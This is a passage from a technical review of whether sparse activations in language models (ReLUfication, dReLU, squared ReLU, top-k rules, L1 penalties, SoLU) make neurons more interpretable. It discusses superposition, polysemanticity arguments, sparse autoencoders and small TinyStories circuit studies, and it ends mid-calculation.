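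The distribution of inputs to the activation function barely changed during fine-tuning, which made it possible to predict how sparse a model would become before converting it. This suggests that ReLUfication mostly turns small activations into exact zeros and leaves the neurons responding to much the same things as before. A stable distribution doesn't prove that every neuron kept its role. But if most did, the converted Falcon has about as much superposition as the original, even though 94% of its activations are zero, and we shouldn't expect its neurons to be easier to interpret.

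The second stage may have a larger effect because a ReLU after a normalization layer gives each block's input a privileged basis. Individual coordinates are therefore more likely to be interpretable than in an ordinary model.

### Why gated models resist

Llama ended up with far fewer zeros than Falcon, probably because Llama's MLP blocks are gated. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 40% sparsity for the original Llama-2-7B and 67% for a ReLUfied version. Raising ReLU's threshold so that it also removes small positive values increased sparsity only to 71%.

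Their starting figure of 40% seems inconsistent with the 0% that Mirzadeh and colleagues report for the first Llama 7B. A SiLU model has almost no exact zeros, so the 40% presumably includes activations that are small but nonzero. The starting figures are not comparable, although the final figures are fairly close.

ReLUfication puts a ReLU on the gate alone, so a hidden activation is zero only when the gate's input is negative. Song and colleagues saw that many values of the second projection were negative too, and that ReLUfication did nothing with them. Their alternative, dReLU, applies ReLU to both factors:

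h = max(0, x · w_g) · max(0, x · w_u)

Now either factor can make the neuron's output zero. If the gate is zero 67% of the time and the second factor is negative half the time, independently of the gate, then 1 − 0.33 × 0.5, or about 84%, of activations are zero. In training, Song and colleagues got close to 90%.

dReLU also changes what a neuron can express. With ReLU on the gate alone, h can be positive or negative, so a neuron can push the residual stream along its output vector or in the opposite direction, and might represent a different property each way. With dReLU, it can only push forward. That removes one possible source of polysemanticity, though Song and colleagues chose dReLU for its zeros.

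A 300-million-parameter model with dReLU reached almost the same training loss (3.154) as one of the same size with SwiGLU, the usual gated block with SiLU (3.146). Setting all but the largest 10% of activations to zero raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy, for which lower is better) from 28.45 to 29.19 in the dReLU model and from 28.48 to 112.36 in the SwiGLU model.

Next they converted two open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 47B, with 150 billion tokens of further training. About 90% of the neurons in the converted Mistral are inactive on an average token, and the converted models generate text two to five times as fast. Average benchmark scores rose from 61.6 to 63.7 for Mistral and from 69.3 to 71.8 for Mixtral. These gains can't be credited to dReLU, because the converted models had also trained on new data, including mathematics problems. Mistral's largest gain, from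 40.2 to 50.8, was on a mathematics test, and it got worse on two tests of common-sense reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A fair comparison would give the original SwiGLU models the same extra training.

### Sparse models in current use

ReLU has not replaced SwiGLU, which Liu and colleagues still describe as the most widely adopted gated design, citing Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. But several recent models have sparse activations, and their developers used different methods to produce them.

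Squared ReLU outputs ReLU(a)². It is zero for exactly the same inputs as ReLU, but it spreads the remaining activations further apart, turning 0.1 into 0.01 and 3 into 9. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured two models that use it, neither trained with a sparsity penalty. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B, 92.7% of hidden activations were zero on average, and 91.8% were zero in the least sparse of 256 batches. In Modded-NanoGPT, which has 162 million parameters, about half the activations were zero at the start of training and 82% later on.

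Shvetsov and colleagues found that squared ReLU gave a small GPT model a lower loss than ReLU or GELU but also amplified unusually large activations in some layers. An SAE minimizes squared error, so a few huge activations could dominate its training unless the researcher rescales them.

Zhu and colleagues used the zeros to save memory during training. The GPU has to store activations from the forward pass for the backward pass. Their method stores one bit per activation to mark whether it is zero, plus the values of the nonzero ones. At 90% sparsity this takes about a sixth of the usual space and loses no information. Total memory per token fell by about 30% in both models. The matrix multiplications remain dense, because tokens in a training batch activate different neurons.

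Chong You and colleagues at Google pretrained a version of Gemma 2 with an approximate top-k rule that keeps about 8% of MLP neurons active on each token. Sorting thousands of activations to find the largest can make training up to ten times slower, so they estimate a threshold instead. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of a layer's inputs to the activation function and assume the inputs follow a bell curve. For 8%, the threshold is then about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. They subtract the threshold from every input and set negative results to zero. The number of active neurons can therefore vary somewhat from token to token, unlike under a strict top-k rule.

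The design also saves work on the input weights. About half the coordinates of the block's input decide which neurons are active, and the processor uses the other half only for those neurons. When each token can attend to at most 256 earlier tokens, the model needs 2.5 times fewer operations than Gemma 2 and scores about as well on standard tests. It generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and 1.40 times as fast on a GPU.

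Gemma 3n, a later open model, also has top-k layers. The default configuration in Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation sets a sparsity of 95% for the first 10 of the model's 35 layers and none for the rest. Each sparse layer therefore has about 820 of its 16,384 neurons active. Differences between the sparse layers and the others would be hard to attribute to sparsity, because early and late layers differ in ordinary models too.

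*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used sparsity to speed up pretraining. The models use squared ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, but GPUs can exploit zeros only when they fall in certain regular patterns. The researchers therefore sort the neurons into clusters, usually 16, and a router sends each token to the clusters that match it best. They also prune the weights so that at most two in every group of four are nonzero.

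Sparse training hurts the model if it continues to the end, so the last part of training is dense. A 1-billion-parameter model trained for 30,000 sparse steps and then 30,000 dense ones finished with a loss of 2.755, compared with 2.758 for an ordinary model. With 50,000 sparse steps out of 60,000, average accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of dense training, with 38,000 dense steps after 10,000 sparse ones.

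Madhyastha and colleagues report that training is 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, but the figures for their two best recipes are 1.35 and 1.39. These are estimates from operation counts and timings of single matrix multiplications, not timings of whole training runs. The finished models are also a poor test of sparse training for interpretability, because they were trained with sparse weights as well as sparse activations, and the dense steps at the end could have undone the effects of both.

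Liu and colleagues show that a model can be fast without any sparse training. They took ordinary SwiGLU models and set the smallest 70% of hidden activations to zero on each token. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. To avoid computing every activation in full, their method quickly estimates them with compressed weights, then computes exactly only the neurons with large estimates. It generates text up to 1.99 times as fast. The result also makes the distinction between sparse and dense models less clear, because every neuron in a SwiGLU model has a nonzero activation on nearly every token, but most contribute very little.

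### An L1 penalty in models of up to 2 billion parameters

Of these studies, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* offers the cleanest comparison between sparse and ordinary models. Researchers at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained gated ReLU models of four sizes on 10 to 40 billion tokens of web text. At each size, they trained one model without a penalty and one with an L1 penalty (λ = 0.00002) on the hidden activations, keeping the data and other settings the same. All the models have 5,632 neurons per layer, and the larger ones have more layers.

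| Parameters | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Inference speed | Energy per token | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

Accuracy here is the average over seven multiple-choice tests. The sparse models also needed 19–28% less memory to train at the three smaller sizes. At the largest size, the researchers used the saved memory for bigger batches, which is one reason training sped up so much.

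The gains depend on new GPU code. One routine computes all the gates and packs the nonzero ones together in small groups before writing them to memory. A second routine goes through the packed gates and, for each one, loads the neuron's other two sets of weights, computes the neuron's contribution and adds it to the output. Unlike most earlier methods, the code works on thousands of tokens at once.

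Even when 99.5% of a layer's activations are zero, the processor still has to compute every gate and all of the attention, which helps explain why the speedup is only about 20%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each layer has about 34.6 million MLP weights and 16.8 million attention weights, and the zeros allow the processor to skip at most two-thirds of the MLP weights. By that count, the model could be at most about 1.8 times as fast. Adding more zeros would hardly help, since the existing ones already save nearly all the work that zeros can save.

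#### How much sparsity costs

The researchers tried eight penalty strengths on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from zero to λ = 0.0001. Without a penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer (16%) were active on a token. The other 84% of activations were zero, which does not fit the paper's description of this model as having "more than 20% sparsity". At λ = 0.00002, the average was 29 neurons, or 0.5%. At the strongest setting, the average was less than one neuron.

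According to the paper, the loss stays within 2% of the unpenalized model's, with essentially no drop in accuracy, up to λ = 0.00003, and performance degrades once fewer than 0.5% of neurons are active. But at λ = 0.00003, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.8%, and from 46.6% to 44.7% in a version without gates. These drops are about as large as the 1.8 points gained by increasing the model from 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and training it on 50% more tokens. The recommended λ = 0.00002 is therefore close to the point where the penalty starts to reduce accuracy substantially.

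Even at that setting, the loss rose by 1.9%, which raised perplexity by about 4.3%. A SiLU model of the same size did slightly better than the unpenalized ReLU model, with a loss of 2.240 against 2.255 and an accuracy of 47.1%. Moving from SiLU to the sparse recipe would thus raise perplexity by about 6%. That increase is modest given how far the number of active neurons fell, but "negligible", the paper's word, understates it.

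The researchers counted a neuron as dead if it stayed at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens, so some of the 30% or more that were dead at this setting may respond to something very rare. Dead neurons don't explain why sparsity harmed performance so little. A version of the model in which the researchers revived dead neurons was just as sparse and had almost the same loss (2.298 against 2.297), with an accuracy of 46.6%.

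Shvetsov and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about high sparsity. They set the sparsity level directly in a small GPT model and three other kinds of network, either with a top-k rule or by shifting the inputs to ReLU. Across 79 combinations of model and sparsity level, performance was nearly flat until about 70% of activations were zero, then fell sharply. Their fitted curve implies a loss of about 11% of peak performance at 90% zeros.

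The models in the two studies differ greatly in size and design, and either difference could explain much of the disagreement. How the sparsity was produced may also matter, since the methods of Shvetsov and colleagues, unlike an L1 penalty, hold sparsity near a preset level. But a preset level can't be the whole problem, since You and colleagues kept Gemma 2's performance almost intact with 8% of neurons active.

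#### Where the active neurons are

The number of active neurons varied widely around the average of 29. In every layer, the token with the most active neurons often had more than ten times the average. Tokens at the very start of a sequence activated far more neurons than later ones, perhaps because the model had no context yet. Even at the strongest penalty, where the average was below one, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred neurons.

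The number of active neurons also varied by layer. It was lowest in the first two layers, then rose to a peak around layer 6 of 28. Without the penalty, the peak was around layer 13, and with the strongest penalty there were two peaks, near the second layer and at the last. The penalty therefore changes both how many neurons are active and where they are in the network. A researcher who compares a sparse model with an ordinary one at a single layer might be comparing different stages of the computation.

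Larger models were sparser per layer, with an average of 39 active neurons in the smallest and 24 in the largest. The researchers take this as a sign that sparsity suits large models, which is true for speed. But explaining a model's behavior on one token involves all its layers, and the largest model has 38 while the smallest has 8. The total number of active neurons per token therefore rises from about 310 to about 910.

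### What interpretability can take from this work

Neither *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* nor the study by Madhyastha and colleagues trained an SAE or scored the interpretability of any neuron. The results above from the other studies also concern how many activations are zero, speed, memory and accuracy. The Sakana AI and NVIDIA researchers call sparsity an interpretable lens on the model, by which they mean that the number of active neurons shows which tokens take the most computation. They did not examine what individual neurons respond to.

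Their recipe needs only ReLU and one extra term in the loss, with no change to the other training settings. Their work also supplies evidence that interpretability researchers lacked in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition with an L1 penalty would badly hurt a real model's performance. A model can have 99.5% zeros in its hidden layers while its cross-entropy worsens by about 2%. This doesn't show that Elhage and colleagues were wrong, because nobody measured how much superposition the penalty removed. It may have removed very little, which could be why performance fell so little.

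Some models are also available to study, though most are awkward to use as evidence. Nemotron-H and Gemma 3n have no counterparts that differ only in sparsity. Song and colleagues released their converted Mistral, which can be compared with the original, but the two also differ by 150 billion tokens of training. The L1 models and their unpenalized counterparts are the best-matched pairs, and training an SAE on each model would test fairly directly whether sparse training helps.

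Faster inference and interpretability also call for different kinds of sparsity. Engineers can delete a dead neuron to save memory, but for interpretability it only inflates the sparsity figure. Engineers also want zeros to fall in patterns that suit the hardware, which is why Madhyastha and colleagues let a neuron fire only when the router picks its cluster. For interpretability, a neuron that represents one feature should fire whenever that feature is present, regardless of whether its neighbors fire.

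Enough sparsity to speed up inference may also be far too little to remove superposition. Without a penalty, the average neuron in the 1.5-billion-parameter model is active on about one token in 6. At the recommended setting, if 30% of neurons are dead, the average living neuron is active on about one token in 140. A typical neuron still fires thousands of times more often than a minor public figure is mentioned in text, so one neuron could represent many such people with only rare interference between them.

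## Why can a sparsely firing neuron still respond to unrelated things?

Even if sparse training removed all superposition, a model's neurons might still respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic came to this view after trying to make neurons interpretable by design. They first used an activation function that makes neurons compete, and later trained models in which only one neuron could fire on each token.

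### Softmax Linear Units

An ordinary activation function such as GELU treats each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with SoLU, which makes each neuron's output depend on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, which is the exponential of that input divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the neurons. Large inputs therefore suppress small ones. With four neurons, inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) give outputs of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A feature that lies along one neuron's axis, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over all four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter. SoLU makes most activations small but not exactly zero, whereas a top-k rule sets all but the k largest to zero.

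Models that used SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped most in the largest models. The researchers fixed this by following SoLU with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Every SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

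To see whether the neurons had become more interpretable, members of the team judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two models of its size, so part of the increase may come from the LayerNorm.

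### How hidden features got through

LayerNorm removes the overall scale of a layer's activations, so it undoes much of what SoLU does to weak ones. Compare a feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), with a weaker feature spread over two, (1, 1, 0, 0):

| | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

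The raters looked at activations after SoLU but before LayerNorm, where the second feature is barely visible because its activations are a tenth as large as the first's. LayerNorm then rescales the two vectors to the same length before they reach the rest of the model. The softmax's denominator divides every activation in the layer by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels that division, so the denominator has no effect on the model's predictions.

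Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models were using small activations to "smuggle" features through in superposition. One of them checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. The team later added a caveat about the main experiment: a neuron's strongest activations are weak evidence of whether it is monosemantic in general, especially once researchers design models to make those activations look clean.

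The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the episode as a sign that constraining one part of a network may leave its incentive for superposition intact. That seems right for soft constraints like SoLU, but it applies less directly to a top-k rule, because no later step can amplify an activation that is exactly zero. A strict limit on the number of active neurons is therefore a better test of whether sparsity makes neurons monosemantic.

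### One active neuron per token

Bricken and colleagues trained models under the strictest possible limit, with a single neuron active on each token. This rules out superposition because the model cannot use a combination of neurons to represent anything. The neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. The researchers describe these experiments in a few sentences, without model sizes or scores, so their argument depends largely on the example they use to explain the result.

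Suppose the text contains four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally likely and never occur together. Each determines a different next token. The model has one binary neuron, so it can make one prediction when the neuron fires and another when it is silent. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to spread its probability evenly over the other three tokens the rest of the time. The cross-entropy is then (1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3, or about 0.82.

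| Neuron fires on | Loss when it fires | Loss when it is silent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | ln 4 | 1.39 |
| A | 0 | ln 3 | 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0.69 |
| A, B and C | ln 3 | 0 | 0.82 |

The mixed neuron gives the lowest loss because a neuron with two states carries the most information when each state occurs half the time. A neuron that fires for only one of the four features is silent too often. When the mixed neuron fires, nothing in the layer shows whether A or B caused it. This is not superposition, since the layer has only one neuron.

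Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models will generally represent more features polysemantically rather than fewer features monosemantically, even when sparsity makes superposition impossible. They called trying to build fully monosemantic language models through architecture "fundamentally non-viable".

### What happens with more neurons

The example has one neuron for four features. With more neurons, there is less reason for one neuron to mix features, still assuming that at most one neuron can fire at a time. A layer with m neurons then has m + 1 states, including the one where no neuron fires. A state that covers g of n equally likely features adds (g/n) ln g to the loss. With two neurons and four features, the loss is 0.35 if one neuron fires only on A, the other fires only on B, and neither fires on C or D. No mixed arrangement does better. With three neurons, each feature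 can have its own state, which brings the loss to zero.

Eight features show the change more gradually:

| Neurons | Loss if every neuron has one feature | Lowest loss if neurons can mix features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

With six neurons, mixing no longer helps. With seven, it raises the loss to at least 0.17, because any neuron that covers two features leaves another state unused. The argument therefore shows only that cross-entropy rewards mixed neurons when neurons are scarce.

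Bricken and colleagues would probably reply that neurons are always scarce, since language has far more features than any layer has neurons. Their largest dictionary gives this some support, with 256 latents for every neuron. A large dictionary can split one feature into several latents, but even a small fraction of the latents would outnumber the neurons. Neurons might be less scarce in a wider layer trained on simpler text. Korznikov and colleagues trained a wide top-k model on children's stories, and its neurons scored 0.866 for interpretability, compared with 0.667 in an equally wide model without the top-k rule.

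Allowing only one active neuron also makes the shortage worse. Suppose each token has one of ten languages and one of ten topics. A layer can represent both properties with 20 neurons if two can fire together, but it needs about 100, one for each combination, if only one can fire. The shortage is much less severe in a model that keeps 8 or 29 neurons active, so polysemantic neurons in the one-active-neuron models are weak evidence about what happens at milder sparsity.

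However, features can also mix when several neurons fire together. Three neurons have eight on-off patterns, enough to identify all eight features perfectly, with each neuron firing on four of them. Seven single-feature neurons do no better on cross-entropy, but a penalty on activation would favor them because an average of 0.875 are active per token, compared with 1.5 for the three neurons.

### Could a sparsity penalty reverse the result?

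In the original example, the mixed neuron fires on half of all tokens and the single-feature neuron on a quarter. If each firing added a fixed penalty to the loss, the mixed neuron would remain the best choice for penalties below about 0.52. Between about 0.52 and 2.25, the best choice would be the single-feature neuron, which is the kind interpretability researchers want. Above about 2.25, the best neuron would never fire.

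This gets harder when features are rare. Suppose that A and B each appear on 1% of tokens, and the other 98% of tokens all lead to the same next token. A neuron that fires on A alone leaves an average loss of 0.056, because the model still gives a low probability to the token that follows B. A neuron that fires on both leaves a loss of only 0.014. The penalty per firing must therefore exceed 4.2 for the single-feature neuron to be better, and above 5.6 the neuron should never fire. The useful range is higher than before and, relative to the size of the penalty, much narrower.

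These thresholds don't translate into values of λ, because an actual L1 penalty grows with the size of the activation, which a network can shrink. But they suggest that one penalty strength is unlikely to suit all features. A penalty strong enough to separate two rare features could stop the neurons for many other features from firing.

### Are the mixed features unrelated?

The example shows why a neuron might respond to several features, but not why those features would be unrelated. A, B, C and D all lead to different tokens, so every pairing is equally good. In real text, many features lead to similar predictions, and grouping those features harms prediction less. If A and B led to the same next token, a neuron could fire on both without making the prediction worse.

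A model short of neurons should therefore tend to group contexts with similar continuations. Some groups would be easy to describe, such as nouns in two closely related languages. Others would look arbitrary apart from their similar continuations. Whether a neuron that responds to such a group is monosemantic depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role, and that a unit can meet one and fail another.

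So the example can't fully explain what Bricken and colleagues saw. If their neurons grouped features with nothing in common on either side, something other than cross-entropy may have contributed.

### Mixed neurons when there are plenty

Unrelated features may end up on the same neuron by chance. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report, describes a small network trained to reproduce its input, with more hidden neurons than features and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each feature starts with small random weights to every neuron. Reconstruction strengthens large weights more than small ones, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Each feature therefore ends up on a single neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest initial weight.

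Two features may start on the same neuron by chance. With 500 features and 5,000 neurons, the expected number of such pairs is about 25. In roughly half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, so it can keep representing both. Some sharing should persist until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, so making a layer a few times wider than necessary would not prevent it.

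A commenter on the report objected that the network saw only one feature at a time, so features could share a neuron without causing errors. The commenter expected much less sharing if features sometimes appeared together. One of the researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely co-occur. The network also differs from a plain ReLU layer in that its hidden neurons can be negative, as they can in a gated block.

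*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* both note that rotation can also cause this, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, two perpendicular features in a layer of two neurons might lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. An L1 penalty should help here, because it is lower when features lie along the neuron axes.

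### Why squared error might be different

Bricken and colleagues think that SAEs largely avoid the problem because they learn by minimizing squared error. The four-feature example shows why. Let each feature be a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the other three, and let the network output one fixed vector when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't. The best output for a group of g features is their average, which leaves a squared error of 1 − 1/g for each. The average errors are then

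Firing on A alone: (1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × (2/3) = 1/2

Firing on A and B: (1/2) × (1/2) + (1/2) × (1/2) = 1/2

Firing on A alone and firing on both A and B leave the same error. If A is more important and its vector has length 2, firing on A alone still leaves an error of 1/2, but firing on both leaves 0.875. Under squared error, ignoring a feature adds at most its squared length to the loss. Under cross-entropy, the added loss keeps growing with the number of possible tokens, so it helps to spread the neurons over as many features as possible.

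Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found similar results in a larger experiment, reported in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They trained small networks with squared error to recover 512 features from a 64-dimensional input. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Starting every neuron with a bias of about −1, which keeps it silent at first, could also produce highly monosemantic networks. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well at its best setting, but a stronger penalty hurt performance and a weaker one left more neurons polysemantic.

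The number of neurons still mattered when Jermyn and colleagues compared networks with and without the negative starting bias. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons, but better with more than 512, when neurons outnumbered features. The researchers tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is how a network compensates for having too few neurons.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible result mathematically in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They treat each feature as taking up a fraction of a dimension, out of a fixed total. In their squared-error model, the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between may share. Sharing becomes more common as features become rarer, and language has many rare features. Squared error therefore doesn't rule out mixed representations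 in general.

### Mixed latents in SAEs

The same limits apply to SAEs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned only the more common one. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the latent learned a mix of both, with the second about a quarter as strong. Increasing the L1 penalty didn't help, because the second feature never made the latent fire on additional examples. When the features were merely correlated, an SAE with a latent for each one recovered them correctly.

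Chanin and colleagues also looked for this mixing in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B by adding latents to a trained SAE and measuring how much the existing latents changed in response. Mixing fell sharply as dictionary size increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero.

Limiting the number of active latents can also cause mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that the SAE with the lowest squared error for a given number of active latents may be polysemantic, especially when features often appear together. For example, if two features always occur together and only one latent can be active, a latent for their sum reconstructs the activation perfectly, while a latent for either one misses half of it. The theory assumes perpendicular features that are either fully present or absent, so it explains why training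 can favor mixing, but not how much mixing real SAEs contain.

Squared error thus removes the incentive in the four-feature example but leaves others. The bigger advantage of an SAE may be its width. A researcher can widen a dictionary without changing the language model, which relieves the scarcity that the argument against monosemantic neurons depends on.

### What the argument means for a later dictionary

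In the extreme case, polysemanticity without superposition is worse for an SAE than superposition. If a neuron fires identically on two unrelated features, A and B, and no other neuron is active, the hidden layer's activations are the same for both, so an SAE trained on them cannot tell A from B. It can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have a latent that responds to both. In an ordinary layer with superposition, A and B have different directions, which the SAE may find.

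If A and B had different directions in the residual stream before the MLP block added its output, an SAE trained on the stream after the block could still distinguish them.

With milder sparsity, the hidden layer can also distinguish A from B. When 8 or 29 neurons are active, A and B can activate different combinations even if every neuron in them is polysemantic. An SAE can learn to recognize these combinations, and may need fewer latents if fewer neurons take part. The argument about neurons doesn't count against this. Bricken and colleagues write that they explored all three strategies from the toy-model paper, including sparse training followed by dictionary learning. To explain why they settled on SAEs, they give counterexamples to sparse training alone and mention overfitting in standard dictionary learning, but give no result for the combination.

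## Are the neurons of models trained with top-k rules easier to interpret?

The clearest evidence that top-k rules make neurons easier to interpret comes from small models trained on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and was trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. The MLP layers have between 1 and 64 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In 28 of the models, these layers keep only the 8, 16, 32 or 64 largest activations on each token. The other seven, one at each width, are dense models with no top-k rule.

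### How easy the neurons are to describe

The main model keeps 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active. The researchers automatically scored the interpretability of 100 of its neurons. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron and predicted which of 20 test examples activated it. Half of the examples did, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers ran the same test on three dense models.

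| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The top-k model scores 0.2 higher than the dense model of the same width, far more than sampling error could explain. Width seems to help too, though much less. Making a dense layer 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.1, as we would expect if neurons mix features partly because there are too few of them.

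All 35 models share one random seed, so the intervals reflect variation from sampling neurons but not from retraining the model with a different seed. The researchers also scored only one of their 28 top-k models, so we don't know whether k = 64 would give most of the benefit or almost none. This matters to anyone who wants to use a milder rule in a larger model.

A high score means that a neuron is easy to describe, but the neuron may not be monosemantic. If a neuron fired on loud noises and on stones, a description that mentioned both could still sort the examples perfectly. Rare firing also makes the test easier. The average neuron in the main model fires on about one token in 1,000, so a randomly chosen silent example will usually look nothing like the active ones. Using silent examples that nearly fit the description would make the test harder.

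The researchers also looked at 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One fires on phrases like "loud bang", another on the lesson at the end of a story, and another on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. The researchers included weak activations, which is important because the SoLU models' neurons looked cleaner at their strongest activations than they really were. At about a tenth of its maximum activation, the lesson neuron still fires on phrases like "learned her lesson" and "learned that". The surprise neuron is less specific at a similar level, where it fires on words such as "that" and "it", mostly in sentences that don't reveal anything.

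There is also reason to trust the gap between the models more than the 0.866 itself, because a high score can come from how the examples were made, and a flaw of that kind would probably affect the dense models' scores as well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a common test in which a language model sees text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit a description. On 1,001 stored runs for GPT-2 features, language models scored 0.838. A rule that ignored the description and counted the marks scored 0.969 when given the number of marks on the inactive examples. Chen did not examine the TinyStories test and did not find that published rankings are wrong.

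### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Interpretable neurons are more useful if a few of them can account for a prediction. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability, then searched for a small set, called a circuit, that would preserve at least 95% of the probability when all other neurons were set to zero.

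Eleven neurons were enough for the model to predict "eat". Some in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a character's hunger or to a named character, and those in the last three layers promote verbs, including "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

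They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% mark, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

The small size of these circuits is less surprising given how few neurons are active. The model has five layers with at most 8 active neurons each, so at most 40 are active per token, or about 400 over a ten-token prompt. The search therefore had to pick 11 neurons from a few hundred, not from all 40,960 in the model. The researchers did not look for circuits in their dense models, so the result doesn't show how much smaller the top-k rule made the circuits.

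They also ran the opposite test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. Without its 11 neurons, the model gave "eat" only 20% of its original probability, whereas removing 11 random neurons changed almost nothing. Other circuits were less necessary. For a sentence about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the mirror, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but the model still gave the word 90% of its original probability without them, so it evidently has other ways of reaching the prediction.

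A circuit can also reproduce a prediction by a method that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, searched for circuits in another kind of sparse model. One search was for a circuit that did a nonsense task, predicting "is" if a sentence is about a man and "when" if it is about a woman. A circuit of about 30 units did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. In circuits for sensible tasks, some units played a different role from the one they had in the full model.

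Drori usually found smaller circuits by setting the other units to zero than by setting them to their averages, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Korznikov and colleagues used zeros, and their search also rewards any set of neurons that gives the right answer. Removing the circuit from the full model is a partial safeguard, which makes the "eat" circuit more convincing than the "mirror" circuit.

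### The price in width

Keeping fewer neurons active makes the model worse at prediction, and adding neurons makes it better. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final losses of their models:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream. Doubling M lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling k lowers it by about 1%.

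Suppose we cut k from 64 to 8. The loss is multiplied by 8^0.015, or about 1.032. To cancel this, M^0.038 has to grow by the same factor, so M has to grow by

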